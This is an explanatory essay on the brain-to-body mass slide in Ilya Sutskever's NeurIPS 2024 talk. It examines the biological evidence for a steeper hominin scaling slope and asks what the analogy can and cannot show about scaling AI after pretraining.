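# Sutskever's brain-to-body mass slide: the hominid scaling analogy for AI

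## What Sutskever showed and what he argued from it

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a short talk at NeurIPS, a major annual machine learning conference. One of his slides showed a graph from biology that plotted the brain mass of mammals against their body mass. The extinct relatives of modern humans lay along a steeper line than the other mammals. For years AI had advanced mainly by training ever larger neural networks on ever more text, and Sutskever thought this kind of scaling was coming to an end. He took the steeper line as a precedent for evolution finding a different way to scale brains, and suggested that AI researchers might likewise find a different thing to scale.

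Sutskever said little else about the slide. He spent a minute or two on it, about ten minutes into the talk, and gave no figure for the slope of either line. The fullest record is a near-verbatim transcript titled *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲* ("Ilya's latest talk at NeurIPS 2024"), which a blogger on the Chinese programming site CSDN finished three days later.

### The talk around the slide

Sutskever showed the slide in a talk for the Test of Time award, which NeurIPS gives each year to work that appeared there a decade earlier. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024) made an exception and named two papers. One was *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, which Sutskever wrote with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The paper describes a neural network for machine translation in which one part, the encoder, reads a sentence and another,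 the decoder, writes out the translation word by word. Belgrave and colleagues credit it with establishing the design that later work on large language models built on.

On Friday 13 December, Sutskever reviewed the paper and discussed what had held up. He summarised it as an autoregressive model (one that predicts each word from the words before it), a large network and a large dataset. He now called it unwise to have given each layer of the network its own graphics processor, an arrangement that had produced a 3.5-fold speed-up with eight processors. He thought the 2014 talk's conclusion, that a very big network trained on a very big dataset was sure to succeed, had held up much better and was arguably the beginning of the "scaling hypothesis".

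Pretraining grew out of that belief. Engineers train a large neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. Nobody has to label the text, because the word that actually comes next is the right answer. As the network learns to predict well, it picks up grammar, facts and much else. Sutskever's examples were OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models and the scaling laws, which are measured relationships between how well a model performs and how many adjustable parameters it has and how much data and computation go into training it.

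Dastin (2024) reported for Reuters that Sutskever told an audience of thousands, "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end." Sutskever argued that computing power keeps growing, through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters of machines, but the supply of text does not, because "we have but one internet". A larger network needs more text to make good use of its size. If the stock of text is fixed, more and more of the extra computation goes into passages from which the network has already learned most of what it can. Sutskever also remarked that the best learning algorithms need as many data points as the network has parameters, and that human beings still do better. He called data the "fossil fuel" of AI and said that the field had reached "peak data".

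He gave a cause for the "end" but did not estimate how much text exists or when it would run short. He acknowledged that the existing text would still take the field "quite far".

Sutskever said he hardly needed to speculate about what comes next, since many people already were, and he listed three of their answers. The first was agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. The second was synthetic data, text that models write for training other models. He said that even working out what this should mean was a big challenge. *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, a blog post from early 2025 that transcribes parts of the talk, reproduces a comment by Shital Shah that explains some of the difficulty. Shah says that a model prompted to write training text mostly produces text similar to what it learned from, and so adds little new information. Shah proposed using more computation on each piece of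 generated text. The third answer Sutskever listed was inference-time compute, the computation that a trained model uses to reason before it answers. Sutskever's example was o1, which OpenAI had introduced a few months before.

### The graph

He put up the graph directly after this list, as "one other example from biology". *An observation on self play*, a post on the forum LessWrong that connects the slide with one he showed in 2017, describes it as "oddly lodged" in the middle of the talk. The slide does arrive abruptly, but the question at that point in the talk was what to scale after pretraining, and his last sentence about the slide returns to that question.

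Sutskever recalled watching someone at the same conference, many years earlier, present a graph of body size against brain size in mammals. The speaker had said that biology is generally messy, but that this was a rare case of a very tight relationship. Sutskever became curious about the graph ("totally randomly", he said), searched for it on Google, and found the picture he was now showing among the image results. It may or may not be the same graph. The speaker had wanted to show how tight the relationship was, while Sutskever wanted to show that one group departs from it. Such a departure is meaningful only if the other points stay close to their line.

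He did not name the speaker or the year, or give a source for the image. His argument rests on that image, and without the source nobody can look up which species the points represent, how body mass was estimated for animals known from a few bones, or whether the lines were fitted statistically or drawn by eye.

Sutskever pointed first to mammals in general, then to non-human primates, which he called "basically the same thing", and then to the "hominids". He described the hominids as close evolutionary relatives of humans, such as the Neanderthals and, he thought, *Homo habilis*.

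The word "hominid" can mislead. In current biological usage it covers all great apes and humans, living or extinct, including chimpanzees, which would belong with the non-human primates on this slide. Biologists now use "hominin" for species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, such as *Australopithecus*, *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals. The recent paper *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* uses that term for the human lineage. The slide evidently follows older usage, which kept "hominid" for the human line alone. The blogger who annotated the CSDN transcript glossed the word in Chinese as both "apes" and "humans".

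Sutskever was interested in the steepness of the line for the hominins, which he said have "a different slope on their brain to body scaling exponent". He then pointed out that the horizontal axis was logarithmic, reading off its marks at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and that the scale in grams was too, with marks at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

### What a steeper line means

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiples, so the step from 100 to 1,000 is as long as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. This lets a shrew and an elephant share one sheet of paper, but there is a mathematical reason for it as well. In allometry, the study of how one body measure changes with another, researchers usually describe brain and body mass with a power law:

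brain mass = *a* × (body mass)^*b*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(brain mass) = log *a* + *b* × log(body mass)

and that is the equation of a straight line. The exponent *b* is its slope. The constant *a* sets its height, or intercept.

When body mass doubles, brain mass is multiplied by 2^*b*, where *b* is the slope. That factor is about 1.7 at a slope of 0.75, which lies in the range biologists have traditionally given for mammals, and about 2.1 at a slope of 1.1. The gap widens with larger increases in body mass, and for a tenfold increase the factors are 5.6 and 12.6. Larger animals have proportionally smaller brains if the slope is below 1 and proportionally larger ones if it is above 1.

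A change in the intercept works differently. It multiplies brain mass by the same factor at every body size, so the new line runs parallel to the old one. Three imaginary families of animals make the difference plain:

| Body mass | Slope 0.75, low intercept | Slope 0.75, intercept five times higher | Slope 1.1, low intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 10 g | 50 g | 10 g |
| 10 kg | 56 g | 281 g | 126 g |
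| 100 kg | 316 g | 1,581 g | 1,585 g |

At 100 kg, the family with the high intercept and the family with the steep slope have practically the same brain mass. From animals of that size alone, one could tell that both families have large brains for their bodies, but not whether the line was higher or steeper. To find out, one needs species of clearly different sizes within the same family. Sutskever's claim is about slope, so the undisputed fact that humans have big brains for their size doesn't establish it.

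His audience would have understood the graph easily. AI researchers also plot their scaling laws on this kind of axes and look for straight lines, where a steeper line means a greater improvement from each doubling of the input.

### The argument in steps

The inference took him only a few sentences. The different slope, he said, means that there is a precedent, "an example of biology figuring out some kind of different scaling". (Biology figures nothing out, of course. Natural selection produced larger brains in one lineage, under conditions he did not go into.) What the field had been scaling so far was only "the first thing that we figured out how to scale". He didn't lay the argument out formally, but it comes to this:

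1. Mammals follow one relationship between brain mass and body mass.
2. Hominins follow another, with a steeper slope.
3. So biology found a different way to scale.
4. Pretraining is only the first thing that the field of AI has learned to scale.
5. So there may be another.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about animals, which measurements can support or undermine. Step 3 is an interpretation of those claims. A different slope means that the relationship between brain and body mass was different in one group. Calling this a new way to scale assumes that something underlying the relationship also changed, and Sutskever said only that "something clearly is different". Step 4 is a remark about the history of AI. His list from a minute earlier gives it some support, since researchers had already begun with o1 to put more computation into answering as well as into training.

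Step 5 follows fairly easily, mostly because it is such a weak claim. One genuine exception is enough to refute the belief that a scaling relationship, once found, must hold everywhere. Sutskever's summary was just as modest: "it is possible for things to be different."

Sutskever then said that, "without doubt", the field "will figure out what to do". This is a much stronger claim, and nothing on the slide supports it. The hominin departure from the mammalian trend shows that such a change is possible, but not that another will happen, or happen soon, or come to the people hoping for it. Hominins are one small branch among thousands of mammal species, which if anything suggests that such departures are rare. His confidence may have rested on something else, such as the ten years of progress he went on to call astounding, but he gave no argument for it. When he predicted a little later that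 superintelligent systems would truly reason and understand things from limited data, he openly told the audience, "I'm not saying how", and he gave no date.

The first audience member to ask a question wanted to know whether other biological structures in human cognition were worth exploring in a similar way. Sutskever named none, but said that anyone with a specific insight into something the brain does and AI researchers neglect should pursue it. He said that all of deep learning is in one sense inspired by biology, but that the inspiration had been very modest and went no further than "let's use neurons". More detailed inspiration "has been very hard to come by", he said, though he would not rule it out.

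Earlier in the talk, Sutskever recalled the reasoning behind the 2014 paper. If artificial and biological neurons are at least not too different, and biological neurons are slow, then a ten-layer network can do whatever a person can do in a fraction of a second. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this treats the two kinds of neuron as computational equivalents, and dismisses such theorizing as simplistic. The objection has force against the ten-layer argument, which requires an artificial neuron to do roughly the work of a biological one. It doesn't affect the brain-body graph, because nothing in the graph depends on how brains compute. For the same reason, the graph gives engineers no guidance on what to build next.

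## Whether human ancestors followed a different brain-body slope

Sutskever's argument starts from the claims that mammals follow one relationship between brain and body mass and that hominins follow a steeper one. Biologists have studied both claims for decades. A single relationship describes mammals as a whole fairly well, but it describes individual groups of mammals poorly. The steeper hominin relationship has real support, but from very few species.

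### One line for mammals

For about a hundred years, biologists have used a single power law to relate mammals' brain size to their body mass, and have argued over its exponent. The usual candidates are 2/3 and 3/4. An exponent of 2/3 would make sense if brain size follows the body's surface area, which rises with the 2/3 power of mass when an animal grows without changing shape. An exponent of 3/4 would make sense if the brain's energy needs limit its size, because an animal's energy use rises with roughly the 3/4 power of its mass.

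Burger, George and colleagues (2019), in *The allometry of brain size in mammals*, found a slope of 0.75 across 1,552 species and wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody knows why. Within single orders (groups such as the rodents or the carnivores), the slopes ran from 0.24 to 0.81, with a median of 0.64. Sorting the data by order therefore splits the fairly straight band seen across all mammals into many lines, most of them shallower.

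Sutskever called the non-human primates "basically the same thing" as other mammals. He was close about the slope, at least on a graph like his. *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* (2026) gives a slope of 0.80 for 224 living primate species other than humans, with body mass accounting for 94% of the variation in the logarithm of their brain size. But primates have larger brains than most mammals of the same body mass, so their line is higher on the graph.

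The idea that hominins depart from this pattern long predates the slide. David Pilbeam and Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Science* in 1974 that brains scaled differently in *Australopithecus* and *Homo* than in other primates. *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* lists their paper among earlier studies that found a hominin slope above 1.

### The steepest slope in the mammals

The best modern support for the slide comes from *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (Smaers, Rothman and colleagues, 2021), which analysed 1,311 living and 107 extinct species. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed a single slope and measured how far each species lay above or below the line. Smaers and colleagues searched the mammal family tree for branches where the slope or height of the line changed, then checked each candidate with a more conservative test. They found 30 grades, groups of species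 that share one slope and one intercept. Of the 29 changes between grades, 16 involved the slope.

| Group | Species | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hominins | 11 | 1.10 | 0.74 to 1.46 |
| Bats (most families) | 217 | 0.67 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| Lemurs, lorises and relatives | 56 | 0.58 | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Ancestral mammalian grade | 130 | 0.51 | 0.47 to 0.55 |
| Baboons, macaques and relatives | 56 | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.49 |
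| Great apes | 7 | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Seals, sea lions and walruses | 32 | 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.39 |

Hominins have the highest slope in the study, and great apes have almost the lowest. Doubling body mass goes with a 17% larger brain in great apes and a brain more than twice as large in hominins. The change in slope between the two is the largest the study found.

This supports Sutskever's second premise but counts against his first. If slopes changed 16 times, hominins are the most extreme case of a fairly common change, not the only exception to a mammalian law. At this level of detail, slopes also vary among the other primates, from 0.23 in great apes to 0.67 in colobine monkeys.

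The hominin estimate is also imprecise. Its interval is far from the great apes' slope, but its lower end, 0.74, is just below the 0.75 that Burger and colleagues found for mammals as a whole. The evidence for a different hominin slope is therefore stronger in comparison with great apes than with mammals as a whole, which is the comparison Sutskever drew.

Smaers and colleagues also examined why the slope is steep. Hominins and great apes have similar average brain and body sizes, but the variance in brain size is 6.45 times as large among hominins as among great apes, while the variance in body size is only 1.58 times as large. A wide range of brain sizes within a narrow range of body sizes can make the slope steep, even if larger bodies did not produce the larger brains.

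### How much a few species can show

Soon after the study appeared, the anthropologist John Hawks noted in *Brain-body allometry revisited across mammals* that its hominin results depend on averages for "a handful" of species. He was objecting to the study's separate claim that hominin brains grew while bodies shrank. He thought the particular averages had created this impression. For instance, *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals appear in the data with larger brains and smaller bodies than the earlier *Homo heidelbergensis*. He expected the pattern to disappear once researchers added more species and accounted for the variation within each.

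Hawks did not dispute the slope of 1.10. But the slope comes from the same eleven averages, so his worry applies to it too.

*The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* covers 16 extinct hominin groups, including two small-brained species that most earlier work had left out, *Homo floresiensis* from Indonesia and *Homo naledi* from South Africa. The paper reports a slope of 1.19 across all 16 groups and 1.27 for the seven in the genus *Homo*, both significantly steeper than the slope for other primates. However, its own figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.8 for the *Homo* slope, which includes the primates' 0.80.

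Body mass accounts for only 48% of the variation in brain size across all 16 hominin groups, compared with 84% within *Homo*. The earliest hominins in the sample, *Ardipithecus ramidus* and *Australopithecus anamensis*, had brains about as large as expected for living primates of their weight. The paper places the change from this pattern at around three million years ago.

With so few species, small decisions about the data can change the slope a lot. In *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023) think *H. floresiensis* and *H. naledi* do not belong in *Homo*. Without those two, the other five species give a slope of about 1.04, with a margin of error that covers practically every slope in the table above.

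### A curve instead of many lines

Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, question whether straight lines accurately describe the relationship between brain and body size. In their data on 1,504 species, orders of heavier animals tended to have shallower slopes. This pattern would appear if the true relationship were a single curve, steep among small mammals and flatter among large ones, and researchers had fitted a separate straight line to each part of it.

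Venditti and colleagues tested this and found that one curve for all mammals fitted better than a separate straight line for each order, with a Bayes factor of 155.85. (A Bayes factor measures how strongly data favour one model over another, and they count anything above 2 as support.) The shape of the curve did not differ significantly between orders. In the largest mammals, brain size changes about 44% less with body mass than in the smallest. A later paper, *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, extends the analysis to 4,679 animal species, from insects to mammals, and finds a similar dependence on size nearly everywhere.

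If Venditti and colleagues are right, mammals do share one brain-body relationship, as Sutskever assumed in his first premise, but it is curved on log-log axes, so it is not a power law and has no single slope. Some of the slope changes that Smaers and colleagues found might then result from fitting straight lines to a curve. This could partly explain the low slope of the great apes, which are heavy animals.

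A curve that flattens with size would not explain the hominin slope, because it predicts a shallower slope than the average mammal's for animals of 30 to 90 kg, and the hominins appear to have a much steeper one. Venditti and colleagues did not test this, since they compared orders with one another and fitted no separate line or curve to the hominins. They did find that brain size relative to body mass changed at 23 times the mammalian background rate on the human branch, and that primates had been evolving larger brains relative to body mass for some 55 million years. Brain mass increased along more than 80% of the branches of the primate tree and body mass along fewer than 65%, a greater imbalance than in any other order.

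However, a rate measures how quickly brains moved away from the expected size. They can do that whether or not body mass changes, so a rate is different from a slope.

### A worked example with nine species

*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) lists the average endocranial volume (the space inside the skull, which is close to brain size) and average female body mass of nine hominins. For each, it also estimates the brain size expected of an ordinary primate with the same weight and position in the family tree.

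| Species | Body mass | Brain volume | Excess over primate expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Paranthropus boisei* | 34 kg | 481 mL | 51% |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 30 kg | 464 mL | 57% |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 30 kg | 458 mL | 59% |
| *Homo rudolfensis* | 51 kg | 726 mL | 77% |
| *Paranthropus robustus* | 32 kg | 563 mL | 83% |
| *Homo habilis* | 32 kg | 609 mL | 98% |
| *Homo erectus* | 57 kg | 969 mL | 121% |
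| Neanderthals | 65 kg | 1,426 mL | 201% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 57 kg | 1,478 mL | 238% |

Let *x* be the natural logarithm of body mass and *y* that of brain volume. The ordinary least-squares line, which makes the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible in total, has the slope

*b* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²

where *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over the nine species. This comes to 1.108 / 0.830, or 1.33, with a 95% interval of about 0.85 to 1.82. Leaving out *H. sapiens* and the Neanderthals brings the slope down to 0.95, with an interval of about 0.47 to 1.42. So two species out of nine decide whether the slope is above or below 1. Both intervals are too narrow if anything, because the calculation treats related species as independent pieces of evidence.

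The points also fall into two groups, with five species between 30 and 34 kg, four between 51 and 65 kg, and none in between. A line through the centres of the two groups has a slope of 1.29, nearly the same as the full calculation gives. The steep slope therefore mainly reflects the difference between two groups, one made up mostly of older species and the other mostly of younger ones.

Such a line cannot explain the difference in brain size between *H. erectus* and *H. sapiens*. Both are listed at 57 kg, yet the brain of *H. sapiens* is 53% larger. Any rule that predicts brain size from body mass alone must give the two species the same brain size. The fitted line gives both about 1,110 mL, which is too much for *H. erectus* and far too little for *H. sapiens*. The equal weights are partly an accident of this data set, but other estimates also leave most of the difference unexplained. *The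 Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* lists *H. erectus* at 62 kg and fossil *H. sapiens* at 65 kg. Even at that paper's steep slope of 1.27, the extra weight would account for a brain only about 8% larger, compared with an actual difference of 55% in the paper's data.

Body masses of extinct species are uncertain because researchers estimate them from bones. Miller and colleagues estimate *P. boisei* at 34 kg, based on a single female. The 2026 paper, which doesn't separate the sexes, gives 52 kg. For Neanderthals, the two estimates are 65 and 88 kg. Differences this large are enough to change the slope of a line fitted to nine points.

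Miller and colleagues described a series of shifts toward a larger brain at a given body mass, rather than one steep line for all hominins. One shift came as hominins diverged from other primates, and another as humans and Neanderthals diverged from other hominins. This is closer to a line that keeps moving up than to a line with a new slope. Their evidence for distinct shifts is mixed. A model with shifts clearly outperformed a simpler model of random drift on one version of the hominin family tree, but the simpler model did better on the other version. On both trees, every hominin had a brain at least 50% larger than expected.

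### Growth over time

Later hominins tended to have larger bodies as well as larger brains. Gardner, Püschel and colleagues (2026), in *Competing models of hominin body size evolution*, studied 386 specimens and found strong evidence for a marked rise in body mass in the later species of *Homo*. Because body mass rose over time, a graph of brain mass against body mass makes changes that happened over time for other reasons look like effects of body mass. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* instead plots hominin brain size, adjusted for body mass, against time. The australopithecines fit the pattern of other primates, and relative brain size climbs steeply once *Homo* appears, around 2.5 million years ago.

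In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the influence of body size on brain size from that of time. Using 285 skulls, they tested whether species with larger average bodies or later average dates have larger brains, and whether larger or later individuals within a species do. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible family trees to allow for uncertain dates, weights and classifications.

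Within species, brain size increased over time, with no detectable effect of body mass. Between species, brain size varied considerably with body mass but not with time. Püschel and colleagues conclude that brains grew larger within each species, faster in the more recent ones, and that new species kept the gains because their bodies were larger too.

Püschel and colleagues found no effect of body mass on brain size within species, but this result deserves some caution. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no body mass of their own, so the team gave them values drawn at random from the range for their species. Random values would obscure any real relationship. However, a second way of filling the gaps gave the same result, and body size also predicts brain size poorly within living humans and several other primate species.

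Tattersall and colleagues dispute that brain size grew steadily. They describe the increase as "extremely episodic and irregular" and think it happened separately in at least three lineages of *Homo*. They also point out that brains have since shrunk, from an average of 1,499 mL in *H. sapiens* of the last ice ages to 1,330 mL in people today. On either account, the species on the steep line are stages and side branches of a long history in which brain size changed for reasons other than body size.

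A mathematical model shows how such a history can produce a steep line. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) simulates how individuals divide their energy between growing a brain and growing the rest of the body. With conditions set for *H. sapiens* and no evolution, a large sample of random genotypes grew into adults whose brain and body sizes lay along a line with a slope of 0.54, much as in other primates. When the simulated population was allowed to evolve toward human size, its path over the generations had a slope of 1.03. The simulation can't establish that this happened, but it shows that a lineage can trace a steep line even if its members at any one time would fall along an ordinary one.

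It is even an open question whether larger bodies led to larger brains or the reverse. The slide puts body mass on the horizontal axis, where the cause usually goes. *Bigger Brains Led to Bigger Bodies?* (Grabowski 2016) argues that strong selection for larger brains alone may have enlarged both brains and bodies in the transition to *H. erectus*.

### A scaling rule or a record of change

Part of the line's steepness probably reflects a relationship with body size. The best evidence is *H. floresiensis*, which lived within the last several hundred thousand years, long after *H. erectus* first appeared. Its brain was 417 mL in a 30 kg body, very close to the roughly 430 mL that the line for *Homo* predicts. If time alone had enlarged hominin brains, its brain should have been large. *H. naledi* was also late and small, though its 545 mL brain is nearly a fifth smaller than predicted. The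 effect of body mass between species that Püschel and colleagues found also suggests a relationship with body size.

But evidence that brain size was related to body size doesn't show that the slope was unusually steep. Among the seven older species in the worked example, the slope is 0.95, with an interval that easily includes 0.75. Even that slope mixes the effect of body mass with change over time, because *H. erectus* came after the australopithecines. Adding two late species raises the slope above 1, because their brains were larger than those of *H. erectus* while their bodies were little or no larger.

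Sutskever's second premise is sound as a description of where the species lie on the graph. "Different scaling" would also mean that hominin brains responded to body size in a new way, which the fossils only weakly support. They better fit a simpler account in which hominin brains became larger at a given body mass over two or three million years, and kept getting larger after body size rose with *H. erectus*.

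## What the comparison can show about AI

Sutskever didn't say how closely AI is supposed to resemble the hominins on his graph. Most people who wrote about the slide treated it only as a precedent. One writer on LessWrong took it as a hint at a particular method, self-play. An exact parallel, with brain and body mass standing for quantities in machine learning, would be more useful to engineers, but it fails when one tries to write it down.

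### A precedent

Kylie Robison covered the talk for The Verge. Low (2024) excerpted her article, which also circulates as Digitpatrox's *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever predicts the end of AI pre-training*. Robison wrote that Sutskever suggested AI might find new ways to scale, just as evolution had found a new scaling pattern for hominin brains. Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* has nearly the same sentence, except that AI might "need" to find them. Sutskever did think AI needed new ways to scale, but he based this on the shortage of text, not on biology.

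In *Astounding talk by Sutskever*, Donald Clark (2024) drew the analogy more loosely, writing that humans are different and AI "can also be different". He called this "evolution on steroids" because he saw AI as achieving in a few years what took evolution billions. But the graph has no time axis, and Sutskever drew no conclusion from it about speed.

Even in Robison's more careful version, the precedent shows only a possibility. A later remark suggests why Sutskever might value even that. In a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that once one company had built an AI that learns as people do, its product would show the others how to build one. Sutskever doubted that, but he said "it will be clear that something different is possible, and that is information", and that people would then try to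 work out how it was done.

The hominins are a much weaker precedent than a competitor's product, which would show that existing computers can do the task. The hominin line shows only that natural selection changed the relationship between brain and body mass. AI researchers already had a better biological precedent in human learning. Sutskever told Patel that a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining and knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply. That comparison is about learning, which AI researchers want to improve, and it doesn't depend on fossil evidence.

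There is also a selection effect. Any species able to plot its ancestors' brains on a graph will probably find something unusual about them, however rarely such ancestors evolve. Carl Shulman, who has followed the prospects of advanced AI since the 2000s, raised a similar worry in a 2023 interview with Patel, that human intelligence might have been a freak accident that did not happen on other planets. He thought this mattered little, partly because octopuses became quite sophisticated on a separate branch of the animal tree. That is a fair reply about intelligence in general, but it doesn't address the hominin slope, which arose in one lineage.

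Patel compared the brain's role in AI to that of birds in aviation. Birds proved that flight was possible, but jet aircraft don't fly by flapping their wings.

### A hint at self-play

One reader, a user called jonrxu, did find a method in the slide. The user's May 2025 post, *An observation on self play*, starts from a talk that Sutskever gave at the same conference in 2017. The talk was about self-play, in which engineers train an agent against copies of itself. Its opponents improve as it does, so it always faces a challenge of about the right difficulty. Sutskever described OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 and simulated robots that learned sumo wrestling and goalkeeping. He closed with a slide on human evolution that looked much like the one he showed seven years later.

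In 2017 Sutskever suggested that competition within tribes drove the growth of hominin brains. Once the members of a tribe are about equally clever, he said, their survival depends "less [on] the lion and more [on] the other humans". Slightly cleverer individuals rise in the hierarchy and have more offspring, which makes the next generation cleverer and the competition harder. He joked that at least one scientific paper supported this.

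The post connects the two talks. In 2024 Sutskever pointed out that hominins had scaled differently but didn't repeat the explanation he had given in 2017, whose counterpart in AI was self-play. Self-play would also get around the shortage of text, because agents that learn from one another can produce their own experience. The author guessed that Sutskever might be working on it at Safe Superintelligence, the company he founded after leaving OpenAI. As further evidence of his interest, a commenter added an email from the Musk v. Altman lawsuit that describes self-play as a way to get "something out of nothing".

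The post calls its hypothesis "fairly romanticized", describes scientific support for the tribal theory as half-hearted at best, and acknowledges that self-play had worked only in enclosed settings such as games. It also can't establish what Sutskever meant in 2024. The resemblance between the slides is good evidence that he still had the hominin story in mind. But he didn't include self-play among the possible successors to pretraining that he listed just before showing the graph, so he may simply have liked the graph.

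Patel asked Sutskever about self-play in November 2025. Sutskever said it had interested him because it "offered a way to create models using compute only, without data", which matters if data is the bottleneck. But he called the older form, in which agents compete against each other, "too narrow", because it was good only for negotiation, conflict, strategy and certain social skills. He thought self-play was now used in related methods, such as debate between models, or a setup in which one model produces work and another earns rewards for finding mistakes in it. He also thought competition could make agents more varied, because an agent that sees others trying one approach has a reason to try another.

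This answer does not fit easily with the 2017 story. If competition among peers made hominins generally intelligent, enough self-play should produce general intelligence too, but Sutskever now expected it to produce mainly competitive skills. Either something else made hominin intelligence general, or self-play lacks something that the tribe had.

The biology offers some support for the first possibility. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner (2018) used a mathematical model to compare four kinds of challenge: one individual against nature, several cooperating against nature, one individual against another, and one group against another. In the model, brains and bodies of human size evolved when 60% of the challenges pitted one individual against nature, 30% were cooperative and 10% were between groups. Competition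 between individuals, on which Sutskever's tribal story mainly relies, was unimportant. They concluded that ecological challenges drove the growth in brain size, perhaps with a strong contribution from culture. The percentages are model results, not measurements of prehistoric life, and they depend on assumptions about how much energy brain tissue uses and how skill is rewarded.

Miller and colleagues found that hominin brain growth accelerated, which they consider consistent with a positive feedback process. An arms race within the tribe would be one such process. Shulman described another to Patel, in which language and technology made a large brain more worthwhile, and larger brains then produced more technology and supported more people. Only the arms race resembles self-play, but both would make brain growth accelerate, so fossils alone can't distinguish between them.

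### What would correspond to body mass

There is little published criticism of the slide itself. Critics of Sutskever's biology have focused on his comparison of artificial and biological neurons, but the graph does not depend on that comparison. None of the commentators on the slide asks what body mass and brain mass would correspond to in AI, though any literal parallel between the biological and AI scaling exponents depends on the answer.

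A scaling law for pretraining has roughly the form

loss = *k* × (compute)^−*α*

where loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and *k* and *α* are constants found by experiment. Engineers spend the quantity on the right to improve the one on the left, and the exponent *α* tells them how much improvement they get for their money. To read the brain-body graph in the same way, one would have to treat body mass as the expense and brain mass as the result. But animals don't grow large bodies in order to become intelligent. They grow them to fight, keep warm, digest grass or survive at sea. Nor is brain mass a measure of intelligence. It is closer to one of the things an animal invests in to get it.

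A more natural set of counterparts leaves most of machine learning off the slide:

| In machine learning | Nearest counterpart in animals | On the graph? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Neurons and their connections | Only indirectly, as brain mass |
| Amount of training | Length of childhood, experience | No |
| Performance | Ability to learn and solve problems | No |
| None | Body mass | Yes |

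Miller and colleagues cite evidence that absolute brain volume predicts cognitive ability across primates better than measures that correct for body mass. If so, a model builder should look only at brain mass on Sutskever's graph and ignore both body mass and the slope.

Smaers and colleagues give an example of how badly correcting for body mass can mislead. Polar bears and California sea lions have similar average body sizes, but the polar bear's brain is twice as large, so the bear looks far more impressive on a brain-body graph. Yet the sea lion has 3.6 times as much tissue in regions associated with higher cognition, relative to regions that handle basic bodily and sensory functions. The difference is probably related to vocal learning and other cognitive skills in sea lions. Hardly anyone has given polar bears cognitive tests, so the example compares brain tissue, not demonstrated ability.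 Smaers and colleagues also accept that larger brains are generally more complex.

The explanation for the sea lion's low position bears directly on the slide. Seals, sea lions and walruses have a slope of only 0.23, compared with 0.58 among other carnivores. The main reason appears to be that body sizes came to vary widely when these animals took to the water, while brain sizes varied much less. The exponent changed, which counts as "different scaling", but intelligence may have had little to do with it.

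A more charitable parallel would treat the brain's share of the body's energy as the investment. If an animal's energy use rises with the 0.75 power of its mass, and each gram of brain costs the same, then

brain's share of energy ∝ (body mass)^(*b* − 0.75)

where *b* is the slope of the brain-body line. With *b* = 0.75, large and small animals give the brain the same share. With *b* = 1.1, each doubling of body mass goes with a share about 27% larger. Smaers and colleagues suggest something similar for humans, in whom walking on two legs freed energy for reproduction and brain growth. The counterpart in AI would be a company that spends a growing part of its budget on its models. This parallel is coherent, but it would be a precedent for spending more on the same thing, while Sutskever wanted one for finding a different thing to scale.

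### The opposite lesson

Other people have looked at the evolution of the human brain and concluded that scale itself made the difference. Their main evidence comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who dissolves brains and counts the cell nuclei to find out how many neurons they contained.

In a written discussion with Yudkowsky about how AI might develop, Shulman cited her finding that brain mass rises with the 1.6 power of the number of neurons in rodents, but with only about the 1.1 power in primates. A rodent lineage that evolved ten times as many neurons would therefore need a brain about 40 times as heavy, and a primate lineage about 13 times. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 g and a capybara's 76 g, yet the capuchin has more than three times as many neurons in its cerebral cortex. Elephants' brains are about two and a half times as heavy as ours and have three times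 as many neurons, but 98% of those are in the cerebellum, perhaps to control the trunk. The human cortex has half the mass of the elephant's but about three times as many neurons.

These counts show the change of scaling rule in primates as a whole, not just in hominids as on Sutskever's graph. Humans are primates with a great many neurons. The magazine Sapiens describes the change as a subtle tweak in brain organization more than 60 million years ago, soon after the ancestors of primates and rodents separated. This is arguably a better precedent for AI than Sutskever's, because it concerns how much computing tissue fits into a brain. But it involved only one change of rule, followed by a very long period of scaling up.

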